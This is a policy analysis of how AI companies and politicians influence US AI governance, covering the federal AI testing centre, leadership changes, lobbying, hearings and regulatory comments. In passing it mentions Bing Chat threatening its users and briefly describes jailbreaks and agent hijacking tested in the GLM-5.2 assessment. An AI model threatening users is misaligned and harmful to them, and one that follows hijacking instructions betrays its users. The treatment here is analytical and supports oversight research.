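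OpenAI had an even clearer reason to doubt that this network would serve its interests. In November 2023, McCauley and Helen Toner, who had moved from Open Philanthropy to CSET, voted with other board members to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and both women left the board. Their votes are much weaker evidence that the network was independent of Anthropic, because Toner had recently co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's.

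The Washington Examiner reported that Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit personally from those shares, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic's value rises. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving that November, may therefore face more questions about its future fellows than it did about Buchanan, whose White House salary the government paid.

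## How far the government's AI testing centre depends on the companies it tests

The federal AI testing centre would depend on AI companies even if no staff moved between them. Its staff can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access, and much of the expertise they need is inside the companies. A company could therefore influence the centre by controlling access to its models, without offering anyone a job. But the best-documented interference with the centre came from the Trump administration.

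### Money, powers and mission

The Commerce Department founded the centre at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), but gave it no regulatory powers, so it can't demand a model, fine a company or stop a release.

The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic alone was worth an average of $100 million a year.

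The government funds the centre, so a lab can't punish a bad result by refusing to pay. Private evaluators often lack this protection. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, found that outside evaluations typically happen when a lab chooses to take part or pays for them, and that the lab controls the terms either way. But if the centre's budget is too small to hire many specialists, it has to rely more on what companies tell it about their models.

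The labs also had a formal role in the centre's early work. In February 2024 the Commerce Department launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium to help develop guidelines for testing and safety. Its more than 200 members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as universities and nonprofits. The consortium was an advisory group, separate from the staff who tested models, though *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024) conflates the two. Membership let companies comment on methods that officials might later use to judge their products. Academic critics had the same opportunity, but a large company can usually spare more people for this.

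The Trump administration changed the centre's mission along with its name. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it CAISI in 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Between mid-August and early November 2026, it became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

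NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research. Its staff are to evaluate "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These duties can conflict, because a public finding that an American model is dangerous would give a foreign government a good reason to regulate it. Hiring different people would not remove the conflict, because it comes from the centre's official instructions.

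### What the testing agreements provide

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding that set out how the centre would get access to major new models (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The centre could test models before and after release, but the memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

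On May 5, 2026, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Neither announcement included Meta.

The agreements can give the centre's staff more access than an ordinary customer gets. Developers "frequently" supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. A normal model may refuse to explain how to attack a computer network, so testing it mainly shows how well the refusals work. With the safeguards removed, testers can see what an attacker could get if the refusals failed. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and some tests can take place in classified settings. This matters for tests involving weapons, because a realistic test may involve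 secrets that a company's employees aren't allowed to see.

The company being tested decides whether to hand over a model and whether to fix what the testers find, and it can release the model whatever the result. NIST describes the intended outcome as "voluntary product improvements". Companies are said to supply models without safeguards "frequently", which implies that the centre sometimes has to test a model with its safeguards in place.

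A lab has good reasons to cooperate anyway. It gets free advice from people with security clearances, and it can tell customers and politicians that the government has examined its product. It has had another reason since June 2026, when the Commerce Department, which the centre belongs to, used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The centre itself can't restrict a model, but a company that refuses a voluntary test now has to consider what the rest of the department might do.

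By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Only a handful of the results are public. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The centre's later reports mostly covered Chinese models, including DeepSeek's in September 2025 and May 2026.

### The assessment of GLM-5.2

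One of those later reports was on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, and that anyone can download and run. The centre finished its assessment on July 8, and NIST published it on July 17.

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. It found that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in February.

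The overall comparison uses a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A lead of *d* points therefore multiplies the odds by:

10^(*d*/400)

A model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-rated model solves a task half the time, the higher-rated one would solve it about 91 percent of the time. On a harder task that the first solves 10 percent of the time, the second would succeed about 53 percent of the time. The centre also published 95 percent confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each score is.

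The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 would help an AI agent develop software for breaking into computers, and it blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models used for comparison. But it seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models in tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and agent hijacking (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads). The testers warned that these results offer limited reassurance, because people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however robust.

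NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* criticised the centre for revealing little about how it evaluates models. This is unfair to the 21-page GLM-5.2 assessment, which has appendices on its methods. Its favourable findings also count against the suspicion that the centre exists to disparage Chinese products, though one report can't settle that.

For this test, the centre's staff could download Z.ai's model without an agreement and publish the result without worrying that the company would withhold its next model. To test an unreleased American model, they need the developer's agreement, and they have to worry that it might withhold its next model if they publish the result.

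### The halt to public reports

In early June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out Trump's new order on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article, reported that testing would continue inside the government. Officials worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The concern is reasonable, since detailed accounts of what a model can do might help someone misuse it.

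The order had already moved some of the most sensitive work to other agencies. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Some officials thought this would duplicate the centre's existing work. In July the White House also left the centre off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a programme for reporting software vulnerabilities, according to NDTV. But the Commerce Department was on the list, so the centre's staff may still have taken part.

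Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on June 26 to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued in *CAISI Letter* that published findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick why officials had blocked reports. Khanna (2026) also complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although studying both was one of its tasks under the AI Action Plan. NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment contains no such findings, which is consistent with the complaint.

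The dates seem to conflict, because the GLM-5.2 assessment came out more than five weeks after the reported halt. In late July, the centre and its British counterpart also published a joint test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Yet the Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The most likely explanation is that the June instruction applied mainly to American models, or allowed exceptions, and that publication stopped more fully after July.

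For part of the summer, the public could read about the weaknesses of Chinese models while new results on American models stayed inside the government. This helped American companies, but it doesn't show that they asked for it. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so a report on one reveals less than a report on an unreleased American model.

Without public reports, a company can choose which test results the public hears about. When the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models, the company announced that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell reported in July. The department's decision suggests that officials were satisfied. But if the centre had found the safeguards weak, Anthropic would have had little reason to announce it. If other labs do the same, the public will hear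 mostly good news even if many results are bad.

The rules for the new review system are secret too. In November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to give key documents about the system to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the freedom of information law. The office declined despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

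### Christiano, Burns and Fall

Paul Christiano, whom Raimondo named head of AI safety in April 2024, had ties to two of the companies whose models he would test. He had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and he stepped down as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in April 2024 to join the centre. His job was to lead tests of advanced models, especially for dangers to national security.

In March 2024, before officials had announced his appointment, VentureBeat cited at least two unnamed sources in reporting that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and one source complained that managers had rushed his hiring. These objections mostly concerned his beliefs rather than money from a lab, and anonymous accounts are weak evidence of how widely NIST's staff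 shared them.

Collin Burns had come from the labs more recently. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him as the centre's director in April 2026, but he was out of the post within days.

| Head of the centre | Earlier work | Time in post | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser | Feb 2024 to Feb 2025 | Left after the change of president |
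| Collin Burns | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | About four days, Apr 2026 | Commerce Department replaced him |
| Chris Fall | Head of science office, Energy Department | Late Apr to July 2026 | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Dean of engineering, Purdue University | From July 2026 | Still acting in Nov 2026 |

Khanna wrote that the administration ousted Burns four days into his tenure, but Mitchell reported on April 23 that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Fall. Both accounts could be true if Burns started work before he finished onboarding. An earlier version of Mitchell's article said that Burns would leave the centre, which suggests that he had already joined in some capacity.

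The reason for Burns's removal is uncertain. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributed the decision to Burns's ties to Anthropic, and NDTV noted reports that said the same. This is plausible because the administration had blacklisted Anthropic less than two months earlier. If the reports are right, officials removed him because he came from a lab they disliked, not because of a general rule against hiring from labs. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and nobody seems to have objected to that.

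Fall was a politically safer choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had no known tie to a frontier lab. His resignation became public on July 20, about three months after his selection. A Commerce official told Axios that the job had always been temporary, but the department's April statement had called him the "next Director" without mentioning a time limit. Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced him out. The administration gave no other explanation, so it remains unclear why he resigned.

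Raman had been director of NIST for three weeks when he also took charge of the centre. The department expected to announce a permanent head within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

### Pressure from companies and from politicians

Public evidence of political intervention is much stronger than evidence that a lab changed the centre's work. Officials chose and removed a director within days, and others told the centre to stop publishing. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report relied on two anonymous former officials, so this request is less firmly established than the leadership changes.

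Some people told the Associated Press that a closer link to the White House could bring the centre more attention and money. Presidents are entitled to direct the agencies under them, so a president could reasonably decide that the centre should test for cyberattacks before anything else. Changing a test result, or hiding it to avoid embarrassment, would not be reasonable. There is no public evidence that anyone in the White House has changed a result.

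There is also no public evidence that a lab has done so. But pressure from a company would be harder to see. A lab that delayed access to a model or supplied a less revealing version might leave no record outside the lab and the centre. The centre's staff might also soften a criticism to keep a company cooperating, even if nobody asked them to.

OpenAI's campaign for the centre raises a different concern. In early June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making the centre the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. The company wanted civilian scientists in charge of evaluations, but the White House's order that week gave the leading role to the National Security Agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

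OpenAI asked for a better-funded testing centre, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would not normally do. But its plan would not let the centre block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI also hoped that stronger federal testing would be part of a single national safety regime, which would spare it from dealing with many different state laws. The plan would therefore give the company more credible government tests without much risk that one would stop a product. The public could still benefit, since a centre with more staff would find more problems.

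The administration didn't do what OpenAI asked. By November the centre still had its $10 million and no permanent head, and the National Security Agency had the more powerful role. If OpenAI had captured the government's testing policy, it would probably have got more of what it asked for.

Political control could nevertheless give companies a new way to influence the centre. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. An executive who wanted to keep a bad result quiet might find it easier to call the president, as opponents of the frontier model order did in May, than to persuade career scientists, any of whom could object or resign.

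### Hiring from the labs, and what the remedies would cost

The centre could avoid conflicts like Christiano's by refusing to hire anyone who had worked at a lab, but it would lose many of the people best able to do its work. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows where its weaknesses are likely to be, and can tell when a developer has supplied a version that hides them. Without such people, the centre would have to take more of what the companies told it on trust, so a ban could make it more dependent on them.

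*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes narrower safeguards for private auditors of AI companies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between industry and auditing in either direction. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Most of these safeguards could also work for government testers, who already have to follow recusal rules.

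Disclosure is inexpensive and could cover past employers, shares and any talks about future jobs. But it does not remove the conflict of interest, and it can make a tester a political target. Burns's history was public, and he reportedly lost the job because of it. Testers who expect the same treatment may not apply, especially if they come from a company the president dislikes.

A waiting period for new recruits could apply only to models from their former employer. If the centre divided its tests equally among the five companies with agreements, a tester from one of them could still do four-fifths of the work. The waiting period would prevent testers from favouring their old employer but not from treating its rivals harshly, which could benefit that employer just as much. The centre could reduce the risk of harsh treatment by having at least one person from a different background check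 every result.

Waiting periods for people who leave are more expensive. A young researcher may not want to spend two years at the centre if no lab can hire them for a year afterwards. The government could pay people during the gap. If five testers left each year and each received $200,000, this would cost $1 million a year, a tenth of the centre's present budget. Some would still refuse the job, because a year away from frontier research is a long time in such a fast-changing field.

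Higher salaries would help the centre recruit and keep testers. Paying 20 testers an extra $200,000 a year each would cost $4 million, which is 40 percent of the centre's current budget but only 5 percent of a budget the size of its British counterpart's. Congress might have to relax limits on federal pay. The government still couldn't match the shares that a successful lab can offer, so higher pay would probably help most with people who already want to work in public service.

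A law could make companies hand over their models, which none of these measures would do. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, and a bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by private evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department. Kalkar and colleagues warn that badly designed laws of this kind could lead to regulatory capture, particularly if the labs choose and pay their own evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, but disputes soon arose over publishing the findings. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-led body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. It would have plenty of expertise, but the companies would have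 even more influence over it than they have over the centre.

The remedies for conflicts of interest would not have prevented the political interventions of 2026 either. Congress could give the director a fixed term, though it may have limited power to stop a president from dismissing the director early. It could also require the centre to publish an unclassified summary of each evaluation within a set time after the model's release. This would make it harder for officials to hide bad results and would stop companies from revealing only good ones. But as long as testing is voluntary, a company that expects an embarrassing report can decline to submit its next model.

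## Influence that needs no change of job: lobbying, testimony and technical information

Companies can also influence policy without hiring anyone from the government, by lobbying officials, testifying to Congress, paying for election advertising, or supplying the technical information that a rule depends on. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney 2026), a column in a conservative newspaper, argued that industry doesn't need to capture AI regulations because they originated with big business. If most of the companies' influence came through these other channels, the jobs that officials later took may have added little to it.

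### How experts ranked the channels

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts how industry influences policy in the United States. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former; five with academics and other researchers; six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation; and four with people at European think tanks. Wei and colleagues did not invite anyone who worked at a company developing general-purpose AI models.

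The experts interviewed looked at a list of possible channels and said which were most relevant at the time. The table gives the number of interviews in which they named each one.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, hearings and other direct contact | 13 |
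| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Sharing information selectively, withholding it or distorting it | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to people they see as expert or important | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists, who then influence officials | 7 |
| Revolving door | Moves between government and industry | 6 or fewer |
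| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, hospitality and similar favours | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Personnel moves therefore ranked seventh at best. Some interviewees said the revolving door was not yet a major issue in AI, while others expected it to become one once there were rules to interpret. A think tank expert predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry.

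These counts measure how often experts named a channel, not how much it changed policy, so a channel named in 15 interviews could have had less effect than one named in six. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they looked only at influence by companies, which excluded research organisations such as RAND, which carried out the study and had helped draft Executive Order 14110 a few months earlier. The ranking is also out of date for the revolving door, because Buchanan and Chhabra were still in the White House and most of the known moves to OpenAI and Anthropic had not happened yet. It is more useful as a guide to what experts thought was shaping policy in 2023.

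Agenda-setting is hard to observe because it happens before officials have a proposal to accept or reject. According to the interviewees, companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, steered discussions towards technical details that they understood better than anyone else present, and promoted their own safety practices as a model. One interviewee thought that the White House commitments of July 2023 and Anthropic's policy for managing the risks of its models had in effect set the agenda for regulation. Biden's later reporting rules overlapped with those commitments, which fits this view, although White House officials had also helped to shape the commitments.

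The labs have continued to publish proposals of this kind. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, released a blueprint for regulating AI that he called "people-first policy ideas", according to Semafor's *AI titans influencing regulation*. That summer OpenAI asked for a stronger testing centre, but officials did not follow its proposal.

Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers to new competitors hardly mattered when a single training run could cost billions of dollars. The interviews give little support to Sacks's version of the claim, but they don't establish the opposite version either, since most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured.

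In one count of news reports, the revolving door appeared nearly as often as lobbying. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, examines 25 articles that researchers had shared with one another and 75 Reuters articles from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first set and 3 percent of the second, or about 12 articles in total. The revolving door appeared in 24 and 5 percent, or about 10 articles, six of them about the United States. The large difference between the two sets suggests that the result depends heavily on who picks the articles. News coverage is also a poor measure of influence, because job changes are usually more visible to the public than private meetings.

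### What senators heard about AI

Some agenda-setting does happen in public. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped short passages by theme and identified three assumptions that industry witnesses often made and senators repeated:

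1. AI will bring enormous benefits.
2. Nobody can stop its development.
3. American companies' AI promotes American values, so regulation must not cost the country its lead over China.

The first assumption seems to have become firmer as senators repeated it. Altman told them OpenAI hoped to build tools that could help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but admitted that its current systems couldn't. In the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. He also said he didn't expect a pause in AI development, though some experts had called for one. Leach argues that senators who think AI is inevitable will not seriously consider slowing it down.

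Leach's examples are less convincing as evidence that the senators got these ideas from industry. Senator Cory Booker said in the first hearing that there was no way to put the AI genie back in the bottle, two hearings before Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, used the same image. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a computer science professor who had signed an open letter calling for a pause. Many senators probably held these views before the hearings, since similar ones were common in the press.

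Industry's share of the witnesses is also uncertain. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, which doesn't match the total of 21. Leach's list shows eight witnesses with only an industry affiliation and five more with a mixed or former one. Of the eight, Altman and Amodei were the only heads of frontier labs, and three ran startups and testified about election deepfakes. The five include Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman from OpenAI.

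Leach coded the testimony alone, so nobody else checked whether the passages fitted the categories. The method also can't show whether an assumption changed what Congress did. Congress passed no binding rules for frontier models, which would be consistent with senators thinking that AI was unstoppable, but most bills fail for other reasons. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, so not every lab was arguing for light rules.

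### What companies tell agencies in writing

Lawmakers and officials who know little about a technology ask for help from people who understand it, and in AI many of those people work for the companies. Dickinson points out that these companies have their own interests. One danger is information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the amount and complexity of the information they supply. A small agency may be unable to check it all and have to accept the companies' version.

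In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of such influence in written comments to federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 dockets (the public files for a proposed rule or a request for information) from 10 agencies. Removing very short comments, duplicates and unreadable files left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenter.

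Longer comments usually contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues adjusted for length. Leaving out differences between individual organisations and dockets, their model is roughly:

*E* = 4.01 × *r* × (*L*/*L₀*)^1.26

*E* is the expected number of citations, *L* is the comment's length in words and *L₀* is a typical length. *r* compares each type of commenter with businesses, for which it is 1. Doubling a comment's length multiplies the expected citations by about 2.4, so a comparison that didn't adjust for length would mostly reflect differences in length. The table gives the results for a comment of typical length.

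| Commenter | *r* | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of organisation and relied mainly on websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. These findings count against information capture through public comments, at least when capture means overwhelming officials with technical studies.

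The analysis by Tran and colleagues is weaker evidence against other kinds of information capture. It adjusts for length, even though a company could overwhelm an agency simply by writing more, and it excludes extra attachments such as appended reports. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so some companies may leave the detailed arguments to them. The business category also covers every kind of company that commented, not just the labs.

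A company's most valuable information may not need a citation. A lab can describe unpublished tests that nobody outside can check, or say nothing about a problem it has found. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A regulator reading public comments would not see such an omission, and one would expect a company that is withholding evidence to cite little.

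Casper and colleagues also warn that companies can use calls for "evidence-based" policy to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did. They found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for such policy had ties to AI or technology businesses that the article did not disclose. These ties don't make the article wrong, and many people without them also want good evidence before acting. But if companies control much of the evidence, waiting for more of it gives them some control over when regulation begins. Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should first pass rules that make companies disclose more.

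We can learn little from public comments about private meetings or final rules. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the evidence changed any decision, partly because many of the dockets had not led to a regulation. Earlier research they review found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters had more influence than others over federal rules in general. Private meetings or telephone calls preceded some of the most important AI decisions, such as the 2023 commitments and the postponement of Trump's order in May 2026.

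### Lobbying and election spending

Federal lobbying reports disclose spending on at least part of this private contact. OpenAI reported spending $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic $3.53 million. According to Golem (2026), OpenAI's total was nearly double that of a year earlier and Anthropic's nearly triple. These ratios imply that each company spent a little over $1.1 million in the first half of 2025.

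Spending also rose during the half-year. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter, both records at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that their combined spending reached $3.17 million in the second quarter and that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues. They met members of the House and Senate and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

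Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first six months. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had 86 of the 307 lobbyists working for Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter. But Meta also runs large social networks, so much of its lobbying probably concerned subjects other than frontier AI.

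The Revolving Door Project separately lists payments of $660,000 by OpenAI and $1.54 million by Anthropic to outside lobbying firms in the first half of 2026. Companies with their own lobbyists normally include such payments in their reported totals, so adding the payments to those totals would probably count some of the money twice. Anthropic's outside firms included Ballard Partners, which has ties to Trump.

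The companies and their leaders also spend on elections, often on opposite sides. OpenAI executives helped found and fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates from both parties who are friendly to the AI industry. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Andreessen Horowitz is another backer, and Birhane and colleagues report pledges of tens of millions of dollars. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such committees as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who propose them. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In May it gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association, whose members enforce state laws.

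Most of this money came too late to explain Biden's AI policies. Axios noted in April 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had hardly been active in Washington a few years before. The number of lobbyists working on AI did rise early, by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of those active in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. But that industry share includes many companies besides the labs.

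### Why spending and hiring are hard to separate

Of the three companies, OpenAI had the most former Biden officials on the August 2026 tracker and spent the least on lobbying, while Meta had the fewest and spent the most. If hiring former officials and lobbying were simply two measures of how much a company wants influence, the same company should lead on both. OpenAI might be using former officials in place of lobbyists, but three companies are too few to show this. They also differ in size, age and line of business, and OpenAI's former officials include people such as its chief economist, whose job isn't mainly about influence.

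The timing doesn't separate the effects of hiring former officials from those of lobbying either. OpenAI hired more than a dozen people with national security backgrounds in 2024, Kelly and Chhabra joined Anthropic in 2025, and both companies' lobbying reached record levels in 2026. Former officials may have helped them lobby on a larger scale, or the hiring and the lobbying may have had the same cause, such as the growing likelihood of regulation. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* connects a further increase in the third quarter of 2026 with criticism from both parties and the prospect of stricter rules. In that case, policy was affecting the spending, though the spending may also have affected policy.

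Policy outcomes are a slightly better guide to influence. OpenAI's published requests most closely matched federal policy in the summer and autumn of 2023, before its main wave of government hiring and its record lobbying, so neither hiring nor lobbying explains that match well. In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic had former officials on staff and a much larger lobbying budget, but it lost several of its most important disputes with the administration.

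Lobbying and job moves can overlap, because some lobbyists are former officials. Wei and colleagues found that many AI companies had hired lobbying firms that employed former congressional staff. One of their interviewees said that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The former aide may have obtained the second place, but Microsoft's position as one of the largest companies in the field and OpenAI's main backer could also explain it.

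If a lab hires a former White House adviser to lobby full-time, the adviser's salary is part of the lab's lobbying total and the adviser also counts as a revolving-door hire. If the adviser only tells the lab's lobbyists whom to call and what to say, the lab may report little or none of the salary, although the adviser's knowledge could be just as useful. Someone comparing lobbying totals with numbers of hires would count the first adviser twice and credit the second adviser's work to the lobbyists.

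Lobbying reports offer a partial way to separate the influence of former officials from that of other lobbyists. Registered lobbyists have to disclose senior government posts and congressional jobs they held in the previous 20 years, so a researcher could identify the former officials among a lab's lobbyists and see which issues they worked on. But the reports omit each lobbyist's pay, what happened in meetings, and former officials who only give advice. A better test would compare similar meetings on the same issue with and without a former official present, but agencies would have to publish much fuller records of whom they meet.
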